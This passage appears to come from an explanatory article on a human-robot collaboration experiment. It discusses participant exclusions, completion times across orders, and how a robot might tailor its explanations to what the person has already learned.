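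The researchers also excluded two people who got lost and never finished, both from the group without explanations. This probably made that group look faster than it was, so explanations may have helped more than the times suggest.

Completion times didn't differ significantly on the second order. *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) reports a similar pattern, in which explanations tended to help people in their first collaboration with a robot but did not prepare them for later ones. If practice has already raised a person's chance of anticipating the robot to 0.8, repeating an explanation that would bring it to 0.8 adds nothing and still takes time to read. The robot should therefore carry its estimate of what the person knows from one order to the next, and explain less as the person learns.
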